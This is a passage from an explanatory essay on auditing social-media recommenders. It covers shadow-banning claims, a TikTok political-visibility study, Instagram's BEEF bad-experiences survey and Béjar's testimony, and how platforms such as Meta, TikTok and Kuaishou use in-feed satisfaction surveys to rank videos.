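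Cropping was also unusually easy to test, because anyone could upload a picture and see the result. Two people's feeds can differ for many reasons, and comparing them may not reveal which one is responsible. In *Designing an Intervention Tool for End-User Algorithm Audits in Personalized Recommendation Systems*, Wu and Xian (2024) warn that users may blame an irrelevant feature and so mislead the engineers who try to fix the fault. They cite a study in which groups struggled to choose between explanations because the reports lacked basic context, such as the demographics of the people reporting. They propose a browser extension that records what users saw and did during a test. They also argue that a single user's evidence of harm is valuable even if nobody can reproduce it, since it may concern a small group that other audits overlook. Such a report is worth investigating, though it doesn't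 establish how common the harm is or what caused it.

### Suspected hidden demotion

Users' beliefs are hardest to check when they are about posts that a platform may have hidden. "Shadow banning" means reducing a user's visibility without telling them. Platforms deny doing it, but many also say they give "borderline" content less distribution. Some of the disagreement may be about what the term means, if users count any unannounced demotion as a shadow ban and companies mean something narrower.

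Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, cite a representative American survey from 2022 on how people decide that a platform has shadow banned them. The most common basis was a drop in engagement (44%), followed by checking from a second account (42%). Neither is strong evidence of demotion in a feed, because engagement also falls when a post is dull or its audience is busy, and a second account has its own personalised feed.

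How users react to suspected demotion can make the logs harder to interpret. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes studies in which users who suspected unfair moderation adopted coded language, stopped using the platform or switched accounts. Any of these could reduce a person's audience, so someone who wrongly believes their posts were demoted could cause a drop in views that seems to confirm the belief.

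Large studies of Twitter offer some support for the companies. According to Ibrahim and Girmay, one study repeatedly tested about 25,000 American accounts and found that shadow bans were rare and mostly affected accounts that looked automated. But a rare practice could still affect many people on a large platform, and a user whose account is one of the few affected is right to complain.

Ibrahim and Girmay then tested the claim that TikTok suppresses one side of political disputes. Every hour for most of April 2026, they recorded the public view counts of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts. They compared the two sides on several issues by views per 1,000 followers. When they treated every hourly count as a separate observation, pro-Palestinian videos appeared to have less reach than pro-Israeli ones, with a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance if the observations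 were independent.

The hourly view counts weren't independent, because a video's count at three o'clock is nearly the same as at two. About 173,000 hourly counts contained only as much information as 960 separate videos, and those videos came from a few dozen accounts. Ibrahim and Girmay repeatedly assigned accounts to sides at random, so that no true difference remained. The hourly analysis still produced a significant difference 95% of the time, compared with 4% for an analysis that used one value per account. An in-feed survey that questions the same people repeatedly could produce false findings in the same way.

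When each account contributed one value, the difference in reach was close to zero for both Israel/Palestine and coverage of Donald Trump. The third issue, immigration enforcement, had too little data. The groups also differed in ways unrelated to opinion. The median pro-Palestinian account had 3.6 times as many followers as the median pro-Israeli one. Views grow more slowly than follower counts, so large accounts look worse when reach is measured per follower.

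This result undermines the apparent proof of suppression, but it is weak evidence that TikTok treats the sides equally. The researchers measured the gap with Cliff's delta:

δ = P(account from side A has more reach) − P(account from side B has more reach)

The 95% confidence intervals extended to about 0.5 on both issues. Ignoring ties, a delta of 0.5 means that if one account is chosen at random from each side, side A's account wins the comparison 75% of the time and side B's wins 25%. The study could therefore have missed a substantial difference, and it wasn't designed to detect the demotion of individual posts within an account.

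Anti-Trump and pro-Palestinian accounts received more engagement per view. Ibrahim and Girmay think this points to keener audiences rather than suppression, but they accept that it can't rule suppression out. If a platform stopped showing a post to strangers but kept showing it to loyal followers, total views would fall and engagement per view would probably rise. Only the platform's internal records could separate what it distributed from how the audience reacted. In a case like this, a survey can identify which accounts and dates to check in those records, but it can't show that demotion happened.

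### Finding the cause by comparison

To say that a ranking system caused someone to see something is to say that they would have seen less of it under a different ranking:

effect of the ranking = what a user sees under ranking A − what the same user would see under ranking B

The user's interests, the accounts they follow and the posts available must be the same in both terms, or any of them could cause the difference. Comparing people who chose a chronological feed with people who kept the default doesn't meet this condition, since the two groups probably already had different interests.

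FeedVis came close to meeting it for missing posts. It showed each participant the same friends' posts with and without Facebook's filter, so any post that appeared only in the unfiltered list was one Facebook had left out. But this comparison covers only what a feed would have contained on those days. Over a longer period, a different feed would also change what people click on and whom they follow, which would change their later recommendations.

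Nobody can experience the same month under two different feeds, so researchers randomly assign people to different rankings. With enough people, the groups will have similar interests and follow similar accounts on average, so a difference in outcomes larger than chance would produce is an effect of the ranking. Platforms can also keep a holdout group on an older version of the product, as Instagram has done. Ibrahim and Girmay describe a 2022 study by Huszár and colleagues that used a randomised holdout at Twitter. It estimated that the algorithm amplified right-leaning content in six of seven countries, but found no significant link between an individual politician's party and how much the algorithm amplified them.

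Surveys are much more useful inside such an experiment, because respondents no longer have to explain why they saw what they saw. The researchers can ask both groups whether they saw something upsetting last week and compare the answers. As with comparisons between platforms, the errors partly cancel out, so the difference between the groups can be in the right direction even when neither group's figure is correct.

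This works only if both groups make the same kinds of error and are equally willing to answer. A ranking that drives unhappy users away would leave a more contented group to survey. It also helps if participants don't know which ranking they have, since people in the music experiment behaved differently when only their beliefs about the algorithm changed. Researchers can check whether participants knew by asking them at the end which version they think they had.

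A survey can also help explain a change in the logs, such as a rise in likes under a new ranking. Cen and colleagues point out that users may enjoy the new recommendations less and be pressing "like" more often to push the system towards something else. If many more people with the new ranking than with the old one say they have been trying to change their recommendations, the extra likes are poor evidence that they prefer it.

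## Reported bad experiences and companies' counts of harmful content

In October 2021 Arturo Béjar, a former head of user safety at Facebook who had returned as a consultant to Instagram, emailed Mark Zuckerberg about a gap between two of the company's measures. Béjar wrote that 51% of Instagram users had had a bad or harmful experience in the past seven days (*Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents*, Senator Blumenthal's office). Yet the company's statistics showed that very few views were of content that broke its rules. Both figures could be correct, because one is a share of people and the other a share of views. The first also covers bad or harmful experiences rather than rule-breaking content, and many of the experiences users reported didn't come from a recommender.

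### How Instagram ran the survey

Béjar's figure came from the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF) survey. Instagram surveyed a random sample of users in June and July 2021, according to a company slide deck that became public as a court exhibit (Instagram, 2024). The survey covered 22 issues, ranging from serious ones such as bullying, self-harm and unwanted sexual advances to complaints about crashes, lost passwords or too many adverts.

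The survey had three steps:

1. The system picked five of the 22 issues at random for each person and asked about them, for example "Have you ever received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram?" People could answer that it had happened in the past week, that it had happened longer ago, or that it had never happened.
2. If the person had experienced any of the five in the past week, the system picked one of those at random and asked follow-up questions. These covered where on Instagram it happened, how often, who was responsible, how the person felt and what they did about it.
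3. The system then asked the person's age. People who had reported no recent issue went straight to this question.

Instagram's researchers attached log data to the answers, including each person's country, number of followers and time spent in the app.

The three answer options came from an older survey, the Tracking Reach of Integrity Problems Survey (TRIPS), which Facebook ran on several of its apps. TRIPS concentrated on problems that the company's rules cover, such as nudity and hate speech, and BEEF added other problems. According to an internal page in the collection from Senator Blumenthal's office, the option "more than 7 days ago" was meant to reduce over-reporting. Without it, someone who wanted to mention an older incident might say it happened in the past week. TRIPS also asked people whether they had heard about a problem from friends or the news, so they could report rumours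 separately from their own experience.

BEEF also included a holdout group, whose members had not received the changes that Instagram's safety and community teams made in the first half of 2021. The company chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of one percentage point between this group and other users. People with the current version were significantly less likely to report disturbing violent images or difficulty posting, but more likely to report concerns about data privacy. The differences remained significant after a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter threshold when researchers run many tests. Because the comparison covers six months of product changes together, it doesn't show whether any particular change to the ranking helped.

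### What users reported

Overall, 51.6% of respondents had experienced at least one of their five issues in the past week. Béjar's email calls these experiences "bad or harmful", but many were only annoying, so 51.6% is not the share of users who came to harm. For example, 25.7% of people whom Instagram didn't class as creators felt that too few people saw what they shared.

However, the 51.6% figure underestimates how many people had any of the 22 problems, because nobody answered questions about more than five. If the problems were unrelated to each other, 51.6% for five would imply about 96% for all 22. The true figure is probably between the two, since some people are likely to have several problems.

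The results for single issues are more useful. *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (Béjar, 2023) reports that 13% of respondents aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the past week. *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (Rozen) reports, from a court document, that 19% of this age group had seen nudity or sexual images they didn't want to see, and 8% had seen someone harm themselves or threaten to. In the same age group, 27.4% of girls and 14.6% of boys had felt worse about themselves because of other people's posts, while 8.6% of girls and 14.4% of boys had been bullied.

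Some higher figures also circulate because Béjar's email to Zuckerberg used an early version of the results. Béjar later explained that the percentages in that version were shares of the people in each age group who had reported at least one bad experience, not of everyone that age. In the court exhibit, 54.1% of those aged 13 to 15 had reported at least one. Multiplying the early figures by 54.1% gives results close to the corrected ones, which supports his explanation.

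| Past week, ages 13 to 15 | Béjar's email | Multiplied by 54.1% | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received unwanted advances | 24.4% | 13.2% | 13% |
| Target of bullying | 21.8% | 11.8% | 11% |
| Felt worse because of others' posts | 39.4% | 21.3% | 27.4% of girls, 14.6% of boys |

The corrected figures could still be too low. Only 67.5% of respondents reached the question about age, and those with a bad experience had to answer the follow-up questions first. If 60% of those with a bad experience reached the age question, compared with 75% of the others, a true rate of 54% would appear as 48%.

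*Meta's highest executives neglected to help prevent sexual harassment of children* (Tsuji, 2025) gives the sample size as 270,000 responses, which could mean people or individual answers but almost certainly means people. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a one-percentage-point difference from a rate of 13% takes about 18,000 answers in each of the two groups. If 270,000 were the number of answers, each of the 22 questions would have only about 12,000 in total, too few for that comparison. As a number of people, it implies an average of about 61,000 answers per question, and about 182,000 people whose age is known. Reports that give different totals for BEEF may be counting different things, and any one result is based on far fewer than 270,000 answers.

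### A small share of views and a large share of people

View prevalence is the share of impressions that show a given kind of content, usually content that breaks the platform's rules. A company can estimate it by having reviewers label a random sample of impressions. If they label 100,000 impressions and find 50 that broke the rules, the estimate is 0.05%, with a margin of error of about 0.014 percentage points. Each post counts in proportion to its views, so view prevalence is a sensible measure of how well moderators keep rule-breaking posts off people's screens.

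A person rate is the share of people who had an experience at least once in a stated period. Suppose every user sees 1,000 items a week, and each item independently has a 0.05% chance of breaking the rules. The share of users who see at least one such item in a week is:

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1,000 = 39%

Over four weeks, the person rate rises to 86%, while view prevalence is still 0.05%.

In a real feed, these views aren't independent. A recommender that has shown someone one self-harm video may go on to show them more, so the same number of harmful views is concentrated among fewer people. The relationship between the two measures is:

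person rate = (views per person × view prevalence) ÷ average number of harmful views among people who had any

In this example, the average user has 1,000 × 0.0005 = 0.5 harmful views a week. The person rate depends on how those views are spread across users.

| Average harmful views among people who had any | Person rate |
|---|---|
| 1 (spread as widely as possible) | 50% |
| 1.27 (independent views) | 39% |
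| 2.5 | 20% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |

An auditor who knows only the view prevalence and the number of views per person can conclude that the person rate is between 0.05% and 50%. It would be 0.05% if one user in 2,000 had a feed made up entirely of harmful content. Clustering harmful views among fewer people lowers the person rate, but it can make the harm worse for those affected. NORC found that 10% of users saw about half of all gambling content, which suggests that clustering can be substantial.

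Differences in how much people use an app have a similar effect. If half of users see 1,900 items a week and the other half see 100, the average is still 1,000. If views are independent of each other, 61% of the heavy users and 5% of the light users would see something harmful, so the overall rate would be 33% instead of 39%.

BEEF's follow-up question about frequency makes it possible to convert between the two measures. Instagram's researchers turned each answer into a single value, such as 2.5 for "2-3" times and 10 for "10+", and multiplied the average by the person rate. The result is an estimate of how many such experiences the average user had in a week, though it understates the most extreme cases because every "10+" counts as 10. Complaints about too many political posts ranked twelfth of the 22 issues by person rate but seventh by this score, because the people who had the complaint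 had it often.

Suppose the 8% of young teenagers who saw self-harm saw it an average of 2.5 times in the week. That is an average of 0.2 times per teenager across the whole group. If every teenager saw 1,000 items that week, self-harm made up 0.02% of views. A survey result of 8% and a company figure of 0.02% could therefore both be accurate for the same feeds.

### Bad experiences that break no rule

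The gap widens further if users find content harmful that the company's rules allow. Béjar's email describes a comment on his teenage daughter's video about cars, telling her to "get back to the kitchen". It upset her, but he considered it far from breaking any rule, so a count of rule-breaking content would omit it however many people saw it. Such a count would also omit most fashion posts that make someone feel worse about their body.

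If only one in ten of the items that upset users broke the rules, upsetting items would make up 0.5% of views instead of 0.05%, and the average user would see five a week. If the users who saw any still saw an average of ten, 50% of users would see at least one in a week, instead of 5%.

Some evidence suggests that the difference in definitions is large. According to Béjar, when he led Facebook's user safety work up to 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported didn't technically break the rules. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to outsiders. His notes in the documents from Senator Blumenthal's office also cite 2018 Facebook research in which users rated borderline content as just as harmful as content that broke the rules. But the figures from before 2015 come from people who chose to file a report, so they may not represent everyone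 who had a bad experience. They also predate BEEF by at least six years.

The number of user reports is an even poorer guide to how often people are upset. Béjar told Zuckerberg that about 1% of people with a bad experience reported it, and that the company removed the content in 2% of those cases, which is one removal for every 5,000 people. Some of the others had nothing to remove, since many of their complaints were about adverts or crashes. But people with a serious complaint often deal with it without reporting it. In BEEF, the most common response to a bad experience was to block or mute the account, followed by closing Instagram.

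The number of people who report a problem also depends on the reporting tool. Béjar's earlier team at Facebook found that only 11% of 13- and 14-year-olds completed its original questions about bullying and harassment. After the team rewrote the questions in language teenagers used and extended them to other problems, 82% completed them, even though there were more steps. If a company measured harm by the number of completed reports, a better tool would make the platform look more harmful.

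### Where on Instagram it happened

Many of the experiences in BEEF have no direct connection to what a recommender selects. Among people who said where they had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% chose direct messages, as did 73.1% of those who said where a fake account had contacted them. Rozen reported that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a deposition that most sexually explicit images were sent in private messages. An auditor would be seriously mistaken to attribute all of the 13% or the 19% to the feed.

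People could select more than one place where they received advances, so some of the 68.6% who selected direct messages may also have received them elsewhere. At most 31.4% received them only outside direct messages. If this limit also holds for those aged 13 to 15, no more than about 4% of that age group (31.4% of 13%) received advances only in places such as comments, profiles or the feed. Even these advances may not have come from a recommended post.

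Recommendations may also contribute to unwanted advances by leading senders to the recipient's account. In BEEF, 93.8% of unwanted advances came from someone the recipient didn't know. A stranger could have found the account through a search, a mutual friend or Instagram's own suggestions of accounts to follow, and the recipient usually can't know which. A survey of recipients covers only the advance itself, so an auditor would need logs of what Instagram had recommended to the sender.

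Self-harm content was more spread out. Of the people who had seen it in the past week, 31.9% said they saw it in the feed or in Stories (posts that disappear after a day), and 12.6% saw it in comments. If these shares also apply to the 8% of young teenagers who saw self-harm content, about 2.6% of all young teenagers saw it in the feed or Stories. Some of those posts would have come from accounts they followed, though the system may still have moved such posts up the feed. The feed and Stories would be a reasonable place to start searching the logs.

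Instagram's researchers warned against using the results to rank parts of the app by danger, because people spend more time in some parts than in others. To compare risks, an auditor would have to divide the number of bad experiences in each part by the time people spent there.

The survey asked follow-up questions about one randomly chosen recent issue per person, so someone with four issues had only a one-in-four chance of being asked about any particular one. Without a correction, the answers about where an issue occurred give too little weight to people with many issues. If those people see self-harm content mainly in the feed while others see it mainly in messages, the feed's share will look too small. An analyst can correct this by weighting each answer by the number of recent issues the person reported.

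### Béjar's argument and Meta's replies

In his testimony, Béjar argues that Meta, Facebook's parent company, has focused on the wrong measure. He says Meta sets its priorities by what it measures, so problems outside its definition of prevalence get little attention. He wants regulators to make companies publish survey results, such as the percentage of teenagers who received unwanted sexual advances each quarter. His proposals also include letting users say why something upset them and privately telling the person responsible. He does not think removing more content is the main remedy.

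The gap between the survey and the prevalence figures was part of his case. *The Wall Street Journal*'s *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* (2023) reports that he thought the gap suggested Meta's definitions were off. The arithmetic above weakens that inference, since a gap of this size could arise even if users and the company agreed on every post. His evidence about content that upset people without breaking a rule is stronger. His email also asked what percentage of the content behind people's bad experiences breaks the rules. The answer would settle the matter, but he wrote that the company didn't know it at the time. The TRIPS team planned to find a way to link survey answers to specific content, which would let reviewers check that content against the rules.

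Meta's spokesman Andy Stone told the *Journal* that the survey covered Instagram users worldwide and did not define unwanted advances precisely. The first point is fair, because a worldwide figure of 13% can't be taken as the rate for American teenagers. The lack of a definition matters less here, since whether an advance is unwanted depends on the recipient. It matters more for comparisons between countries, because translations and local customs can change what people count as an advance. Other BEEF questions had clearer weaknesses. The question about self-harm, for example, didn't ask whether the content was upsetting or unwanted, so a news report or a recovery story with images of self-harm could count.

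Mosseri objected more broadly, saying in his March 2025 deposition that self-reported surveys are "notoriously problematic" and that the company does not generally share their results. His warning is fair in general, especially for rare experiences, where false yeses can inflate the rate. With the error rates in the earlier example (a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%), the 8% for self-harm would fall to 4%, but the 13% for unwanted advances would fall only to about 11%. Nobody has published the real error rates for these questions. Still, the true rate of unwanted advances could be close to zero only if about one in eight young teenagers falsely reported receiving one in the past week.

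*His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* reports that Stone called it "absurd" to suggest that user surveys and prevalence conflict, and said that Meta acts on both. The internal documents partly support this. The TRIPS page describes the survey as a way to check whether users notice an improvement when a product change is meant to reduce harm, and BEEF's holdout group served the same purpose. Meta can consistently trust a survey for such comparisons while doubting the exact percentages.

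That is a reason to publish the results with their limitations but doesn't justify keeping them private. Béjar told the *Journal* that he could post his argument inside the company only after removing the survey data. *His Job Was to Make Instagram Safe for Teens* quotes him as saying, "I had to write about it as a hypothetical". Employees who read that version couldn't judge whether the survey was reliable.

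A company under pressure to lower a regularly published rate could do so without reducing harm, by narrowing the wording of a question or surveying people at a more favourable time. The rate could also fall because unhappy users had left. A regulator would therefore need to set the questions, the period they cover and the sampling method, and ask for the response rate along with the results.

### The surveys in the 2026 trials

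The disagreement reached a jury in August 2026, when a coalition of US states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. According to the California Attorney General, the states alleged that Meta had misled the public about the existence and severity of risks to young users. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports Béjar's testimony that internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than Meta publicly acknowledged.

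In a deception case, an internal survey can matter even if its percentages are imprecise, because it is evidence of what the company had been told. An accurate prevalence figure can also mislead if a company uses it to answer a question about how many teenagers encounter harm. The jury would have had to consider what Meta said, what it knew and how people were likely to understand its statements, as well as whether 13% was correct.

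Meta denied wrongdoing. It also tried to keep Béjar off the witness stand, but its objection concerned his use of auto-deleting messages with former colleagues, not the survey's methods. Mekelburg and Poritz (2026), in *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram*, report that the judge rejected the request and that Béjar had also testified in earlier trials in Los Angeles and New Mexico, both of which Meta lost, and in one in Tennessee that was still under way.

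The Oakland jury never reached a verdict, because Meta agreed in the trial's second week to settle claims by 47 states. Meta would pay $17 billion and strengthen its protections for children, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The agreement still needed the court's approval when the states announced it. Neither the settlement nor the verdicts in the other two cases show whether BEEF's figures were accurate, since those two juries also heard other evidence.

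### Independent surveys

Outsiders can publish all their results and repeat the same questions to follow changes over time. The Neely Social Media Index does this in the United States, and Ofcom's online experiences tracker does it in Britain.

The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism and other hatred, has run a nationally representative survey every year since 2019. In its *Online Hate and Harassment* (2023), 33% of 2,139 adults and 51% of 550 teenagers aged 13 to 17 said they had experienced online harassment in the previous twelve months. A year earlier, the figures were 23% and 36%.

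With 550 teenagers, chance could easily move the result by about four percentage points in either direction. If the 2022 sample was of similar size, chance is very unlikely to explain the whole 15-point rise. The rise could have several causes, such as more harassment, more time online, or news coverage that made people more likely to recognise or remember harassment. Since harassment often takes place in messages and comments, the rise is not evidence that recommenders got worse.

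Results for small groups are much less certain. ADL found that the share of Muslim respondents reporting harassment fell from 38% in 2021 to 23% in 2022 and returned to 38% in 2023. If each year's survey had included 50 Muslim respondents, a change of 15 points could easily have been due to chance. A survey meant to track a minority's experience from year to year needs to recruit extra members of that group.

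Surveys that cover different periods are also hard to compare. BEEF found that 11% of those aged 13 to 15 had been bullied on Instagram in one week. The yearly figure could be anywhere from 11%, if the same teenagers were bullied every week, to nearly 100%, if everyone faced the same independent risk each week. ADL's 51% falls within that range, but it covers all platforms, only Americans and a different age range, and it uses a different definition of bullying. People also forget a good deal in a year. Auditors comparing an independent survey with a platform's own should therefore use the same questions and recall period, and ask about that platform by name.

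## Asking users whether a recommended item was wanted

A recall survey like BEEF covers a whole week, and the researchers usually don't know which posts a respondent has in mind. In-feed surveys avoid this problem by asking about a single item, and companies mostly ask whether the user wanted it. They use the answers to measure how well the recommender is doing and to change what it shows.

### Asking straight after the video

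In the Meta surveys that Bakhshi and colleagues describe, the question appeared immediately after a recommended video, below a thumbnail that the user could play again. Respondents didn't have to remember the video, work out when they saw it or estimate how many others like it they had seen, which avoids most of the errors in recall surveys. They could still misunderstand the question or answer carelessly. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024), a paper on TikTok's in-feed surveys, acknowledges that some users may answer at random. If one respondent in ten picked at random from TikTok's three options ("I like it", "I don't like it" and a neutral one), about 3% of answers would be "I don't like it" even if nobody disliked anything.

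Meta's software randomly chose which videos to ask users about, regardless of their position in the feed or whether the user had watched, liked or skipped them. Buttons such as "not interested" give a less representative picture because users decide when to press them. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, most of which said that only a few percent of their users used such controls. Groups of users can also press the buttons strategically, for example to bury a post they disagree with, but they cannot arrange to receive a random survey.

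In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) describe a survey at Kuaishou that asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after a user has watched seven seconds or half of it. By then users have seen enough to judge the video, but the survey excludes any videos they skipped sooner.

Suppose users skip 400 of every 1,000 videos immediately and would call 10% of those satisfying. They watch the other 600 and would call 70% of those satisfying. The overall rate is 46%, but a survey with Kuaishou's rule would report 70%. If the feed got worse and users skipped 600 videos instead of 400, the overall rate would fall to 34%, but the survey would still report 70%.

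Choosing videos at random doesn't produce a random sample of answers, because most people ignore the question. Kuaishou shows it on about 0.5% of views and gets a click on fewer than 2% of those, which leaves less than one answer per 10,000 views. Someone who watched 200 videos a day would answer at most once every 50 days. Meta weights its answers for nonresponse using characteristics such as age, region and activity, and TikTok's weights also account for the video. Neither method can fully correct for how a user reacted to a particular video, since someone annoyed by it may swipe the question away too.

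### What each question measures

Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions, which Meta asked separately in 18 countries in December 2024 and January 2025.

| Question | Lowest and highest answers | What it measures | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Was this video worth your time?" | "Not at all", "Completely" | How the user values time already spent | 76,263 |
| "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | "Not at all", "A great deal" | How well the video fits the user's tastes | 58,872 |
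| How likely is the user to return to the app for more posts like this? | "Very unlikely", "Very likely" | What the user intends to do | 63,708 |

Bakhshi and colleagues call the last measure "Retentive Relevance". A person could give different answers to the three questions. A video on unblocking a sink may be worth her time even though it matches none of her interests and she doesn't want to see another. A clip of celebrity gossip may match her interests and bring her back tomorrow, even if she thinks it was a waste of time.

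Overall, users' intention to return had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with "match your interests". It correlated more strongly with "worth your time" than with "match your interests" for videos about motivation, learning and do-it-yourself (0.69 against 0.55), but the reverse was true for videos about celebrities, technology and fashion (0.51 against 0.65). The researchers averaged each user's answers within a type of content before comparing them, so these figures don't show how often the answers agree about a single video.

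The question about returning also combines coming back to the app with wanting more posts like this one. Someone who opens the app every morning might truthfully answer "very likely" after a dull video. Meta tested the wording in half-hour interviews with eight American users, seven of whom could consistently tell this question apart from the other two. Eight interviews can reveal that a question is confusing, but they can't show how people elsewhere understood the translations. Meta did check the translations by translating them back.

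Small changes in wording can change the answers, as in recall surveys. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found significant differences between asking "Do you like this post?" and asking whether it was good for the world. They also found it hard to get any answer below four on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is a low bar, so it doesn't separate somewhat worthwhile videos from very worthwhile ones. To address this, one YouTube survey offered mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding". "Good" was the second-worst answer, so an auditor who compared YouTube's share of "good" answers with another platform's could badly misread both.

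### Earlier surveys at Facebook and YouTube

Answers to in-feed questions have influenced rankings for at least a decade. Zhang and Chen (2016) explained in *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* that Facebook was asking tens of thousands of people a day to rate from one to five stars how much they had wanted to see a story. Facebook then began to rank the feed by combining a prediction of that rating with predictions of likes, clicks, comments and shares.

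Facebook introduced the survey question "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) reports that the company used the answers to rank links first and, a few months later, photos and videos. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of questions about which posts people found inspirational and which topics they wanted to see less of.

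YouTube described a similar system in 2021. It asked viewers to give a video one to five stars, and counted the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they gave four or five. A model predicted ratings for everyone YouTube hadn't asked, and the company kept some answers out of the training data to check the predictions.

### Meta's User True Interest Survey

In January 2026, Meta described a newer system for Facebook's short videos, the User True Interest Survey model. Each day, in randomly chosen viewing sessions, Meta asks users to rate how well a video matches their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. It converts the answers to yes or no and trains a model to predict them. Meta had previously used rules to guess people's interests from their behaviour, and it compared both the rules and the model with the survey answers.

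Precision is the share of the predicted matches that users agreed were matches. Recall is the share of the videos users called matches that the method had found. Accuracy is the share of all videos, matching or not, on which the prediction and the user agreed. Meta published all three, and together they imply that users said about 39% of the videos matched their interests. For 1,000 videos, that gives approximately these results:

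| | Earlier rules | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted a match, and the user agreed | 178 | 260 |
| Predicted a match, but the user disagreed | 191 | 151 |
| Predicted no match, but the user said it matched | 215 | 133 |
| Predicted no match, and the user agreed | 416 | 456 |
| Precision | 178 ÷ 369 = 48% | 260 ÷ 411 = 63% |
| Recall | 178 ÷ 393 = 45% | 260 ÷ 393 = 66% |
| Accuracy | 594 ÷ 1,000 = 59% | 716 ÷ 1,000 = 72% |

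Meta's exact figures are 48.3% and 63.2% for precision, 45.4% and 66.1% for recall, and 59.5% and 71.5% for accuracy.

The earlier rules did little better than guessing. Choosing videos at random would give a precision of 39%, and predicting "no match" every time would be right for 607 of the 1,000 videos, more than the rules got right. The survey-trained model was clearly better, though users disagreed with more than a third of its predicted matches and it missed a third of the videos they said matched. It also had an advantage because Meta had trained it on answers to the question used for the comparison.

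Meta then tested the model on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. If the 5.4% is a relative change and high ratings started at about 39% of answers, they rose to about 41%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%.

The survey ratings are a partly circular test. Meta trained the model to find videos that people would say matched their interests, put more of those videos in the feed, and then asked people whether the videos matched their interests. A rise in high ratings shows that the model worked as intended on real users, which many models fail to do, but it can't show that the question was a good one. If people say "yes" most readily to familiar subjects, for example, the model could make feeds more repetitive and still raise the ratings.

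The other two results avoid this circularity, but engagement is the measure Meta was trying to improve on, and the fall in violations was small. A better test would ask the same users a different question, such as whether the past week in the app had been worth their time.

### Which answers predict a return

Bakhshi and colleagues also examined whether survey answers contain anything that the logs don't. They calculated the mutual information between intention to return and each kind of engagement. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are unrelated:

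I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log( p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y)) )

Here x is a survey answer, y is whether the user took a certain action, and p(x, y) is the probability of both together. The sum covers every combination of x and y. All the values were below 0.15, and Bakhshi and colleagues conclude that the survey answers provide distinct information. They accept that the values may be low partly because surveys and logs are different kinds of measurement.

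The mutual information between survey answers and a rare action can be low even when the two are closely related. VK's users liked 2.9% of the videos they saw. At that rate, the mutual information between likes and survey answers can't exceed 0.19 bits, even if the answers identified every like perfectly. A value just below 0.15 bits could therefore reflect a close relationship.

A more direct test was to predict whether each respondent would return the next day and watch more than a minimal number of videos. The basic model used 28 days of the person's past engagement, their activity that day, what they did with the video, its topic, and details such as age group. The researchers then added the survey answer to see whether the predictions improved. They reported accuracy and the AUC, which is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person who returned higher than one who didn't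 (0.5 for guessing).

| Model | Accuracy, everyone | AUC, everyone | Accuracy, people with little history | AUC, people with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
| With intention to return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With "match your interests" | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

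Only intention to return made a statistically significant difference. It raised the AUC most for people with little past engagement, who have the least logged data. In that group, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance of returning by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

Unsurprisingly, asking people whether they will return helps predict whether they do. A user about to go on holiday knows something that isn't in the log, and a habitual user may be describing her habit more than the video. So the result doesn't show that the video brought anyone back. It also doesn't make "worth your time" a bad question, because whether a user found a video worthwhile may have little to do with whether she opens the app the next day, and an auditor may care more about the user's judgment of the video.

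### From a few answers to a score for every video

No platform can ask about every video, so companies train models to predict the answer that each user would give. Meta's model for intention to return works in four steps:

1. Meta labels "likely" and "very likely" as positive and "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as negative. It drops the neutral answers, which made the model less accurate.
2. It trains a logistic regression on these labels. The inputs include the ranking system's existing predictions of likes and other actions, details of the video, and signs that the user disliked something.
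3. For each video that the recommender is considering, the model calculates p, the chance that this user would answer positively.
4. The ranking system adjusts the video's score according to p.

If p is above 0.76, the score rises by a fixed amount. If p is below 0.38, the score changes as follows:

new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)

Meta chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty. A video with p = 0.18 loses 0.20β, while one with p = 0.37 loses 0.01β. Videos between the two thresholds keep their scores. Meta set the upper threshold so that 80% of the promoted videos would get a positive answer, and the lower one so that 60% of the demoted videos would get a negative answer. Leaving neutral answers aside, users would have answered positively about roughly 40% of the demoted videos.

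TikTok adds its predicted answers directly to each video's score, alongside predicted likes and shares. Kuaishou has to stop its few answers from being swamped by billions of clicks, so Li and colleagues gave them a small set of model parameters of their own, which clicks and watch time can't alter. This part of the model learns from pairs of videos, one with a better answer than the other:

penalty = −log( 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of better video − score of worse video)) )

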